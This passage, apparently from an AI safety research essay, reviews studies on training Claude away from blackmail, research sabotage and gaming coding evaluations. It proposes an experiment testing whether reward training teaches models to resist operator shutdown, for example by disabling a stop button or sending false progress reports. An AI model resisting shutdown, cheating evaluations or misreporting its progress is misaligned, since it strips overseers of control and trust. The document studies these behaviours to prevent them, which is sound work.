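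Language models can apply a lesson to situations that look very different from their training examples, but this depends on how they learn it. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training meant to stop Claude from blackmailing people, sabotaging research and framing others for crimes. The obvious approach was to train on near-copies of the test situations, with answers in which the AI didn't misbehave. About 10,000 of these examples cut the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent.

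The researchers then produced new answers to the same kind of situation, in which the AI behaved properly and more often explained its values and reasons. These answers cut the rate to about 3 percent. Using nearly three times as many examples cut it to about 1 percent.

Training on conversations about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on that larger set, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In these conversations, the user faced the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, while the AI only gave advice. They count as analogues here because someone is tempted to evade control but the AI has nothing to gain. The lesson carried over to tests in which the AI could use tools and act for itself. In a broader audit of behaviour, the model trained on advice also did better than the models trained on near-copies.

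Most of the difference came from the quality of the answers. The last step in producing them was to rewrite each one to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. Two sets of conversations with the same structure, and similar on the surface, therefore led to very different results, so how closely situations match does not by itself predict what a model will learn.

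Small surface changes to the training conversations also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took conversations in which users made harmful requests, then added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request. Rewarding a model in both the altered and original conversations improved its behaviour in the tests faster than using the originals alone. The presence of tools in training may have led the model to apply the same principles in other conversations with tools.

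These experiments taught models to respect oversight, whereas the worry is that analogues will teach models to escape it. There is no obvious reason why only good lessons should carry over between situations. Still, an analogue that teaches escape would usually reward actions without explaining them, and training without explanations worked worst in these experiments. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

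Other developers' results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports training a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI systems. The model chose worse actions in situations similar to the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after training on reasoning. Nor did it extend to more realistic tests of conversation and tool use, where models trained on documents about good AI behaviour scored about the same as models trained on documents about bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues' documents had a more lasting effect, but the reward training that followed encouraged the same behaviour.

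The results of Khursheed and colleagues support the same conclusion. They gave a model a written rule against gaming evaluations and rewarded it for following the rule in conversation, while also rewarding it for solving coding tasks in which cheating earned reward. Questions about the rules made up about a quarter of each training step, but the model cheated on coding tests as often as one trained without them. On tasks outside coding, where training had not rewarded cheating, models that had learned the rules cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same coding training.

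In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement carries weight because it comes from people who see many training runs, but it doesn't show which kinds of lesson stay narrow.

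### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these studies trained a learner in an analogue of shutdown and then tested it on people who could stop it. Such an experiment could reuse the dropped connection. Researchers would train copies of one language model by reward on the same computer tasks, varying only what happens to the job.

| Group | What happens in training | Return for using the keep-alive command | Return for working |
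|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue | The server cuts off half of the jobs, and the command prevents it | 9 | 6.5 |
| No control | The server cuts off half of the jobs, and the command does nothing | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| No interruption | The server never cuts off a job | 9 | 10 |
| Direct | A simulated operator stops half of the jobs, and the learner can block the stop | 9 | 6.5 |

The second and third groups are controls that see the same screens and tasks as the first group but gain nothing from preventing an interruption. If further training makes a model more willing to talk about resisting shutdown, as Ye and colleagues suspect, the effect should appear in these groups too. The fourth group shows how much resistance to expect when training closely resembles the test.

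The researchers would split the first group in two. One half would face only dropped connections, while the other would also face full disks, expired licences and crashed programs, so that no single command always worked for it. A further group could be fine-tuned on transcripts from successful learners, which would separate the effect of examples from the effect of reward.

The test would use human operators who took no part in training. Each would work with the model by text on an ordinary job in a sealed computer system. In some sessions the operator would stop the job halfway and give a reason. In others the operator would cancel the task while paid work remained, or someone without authority would send the stop message. The model could properly ask for more time or explain what would be lost, but disabling a stop button in its workspace or sending a false progress report would count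 as interference. The operator would have a second stop switch outside the system that the model could neither see nor reach.

Researchers should move the tests further from the training setup in steps, starting with a renamed command, then an automatic scheduler, then an operator played by a language model, and finally a person. This would show where resistance faded, if it did. Most sessions should end normally, because stopping every session may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

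The researchers should also measure knowledge separately. Before a session, a fresh copy of the model could read about the job and the operator, then predict how the operator would respond to each possible action. The researchers would compare these predictions with what operators actually did. If the analogue group interfered more than the controls but predicted operators' responses no better, the analogue would have changed the model's disposition but not its knowledge. This may be the most likely kind of effect, since language models already know a good deal about shutdown from text.

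The human part would take a manageable amount of time. If 2 percent of models in the control groups interfere with the operator, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 6 percent would require about 370 stopped sessions per group, or roughly 93 hours per group at 15 minutes a session. The sessions should be spread over several training runs, since some of the effects that Ye and colleagues found disappeared on retraining.

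The cases would then distinguish the three rules. A learner with a local habit would behave like the controls once the command was renamed. One that had learned to clear away obstacles would resist the operator who stopped the job halfway but accept the cancellation. One that had learned the general relation would resist both and ignore the stranger, whose message could not end anything.
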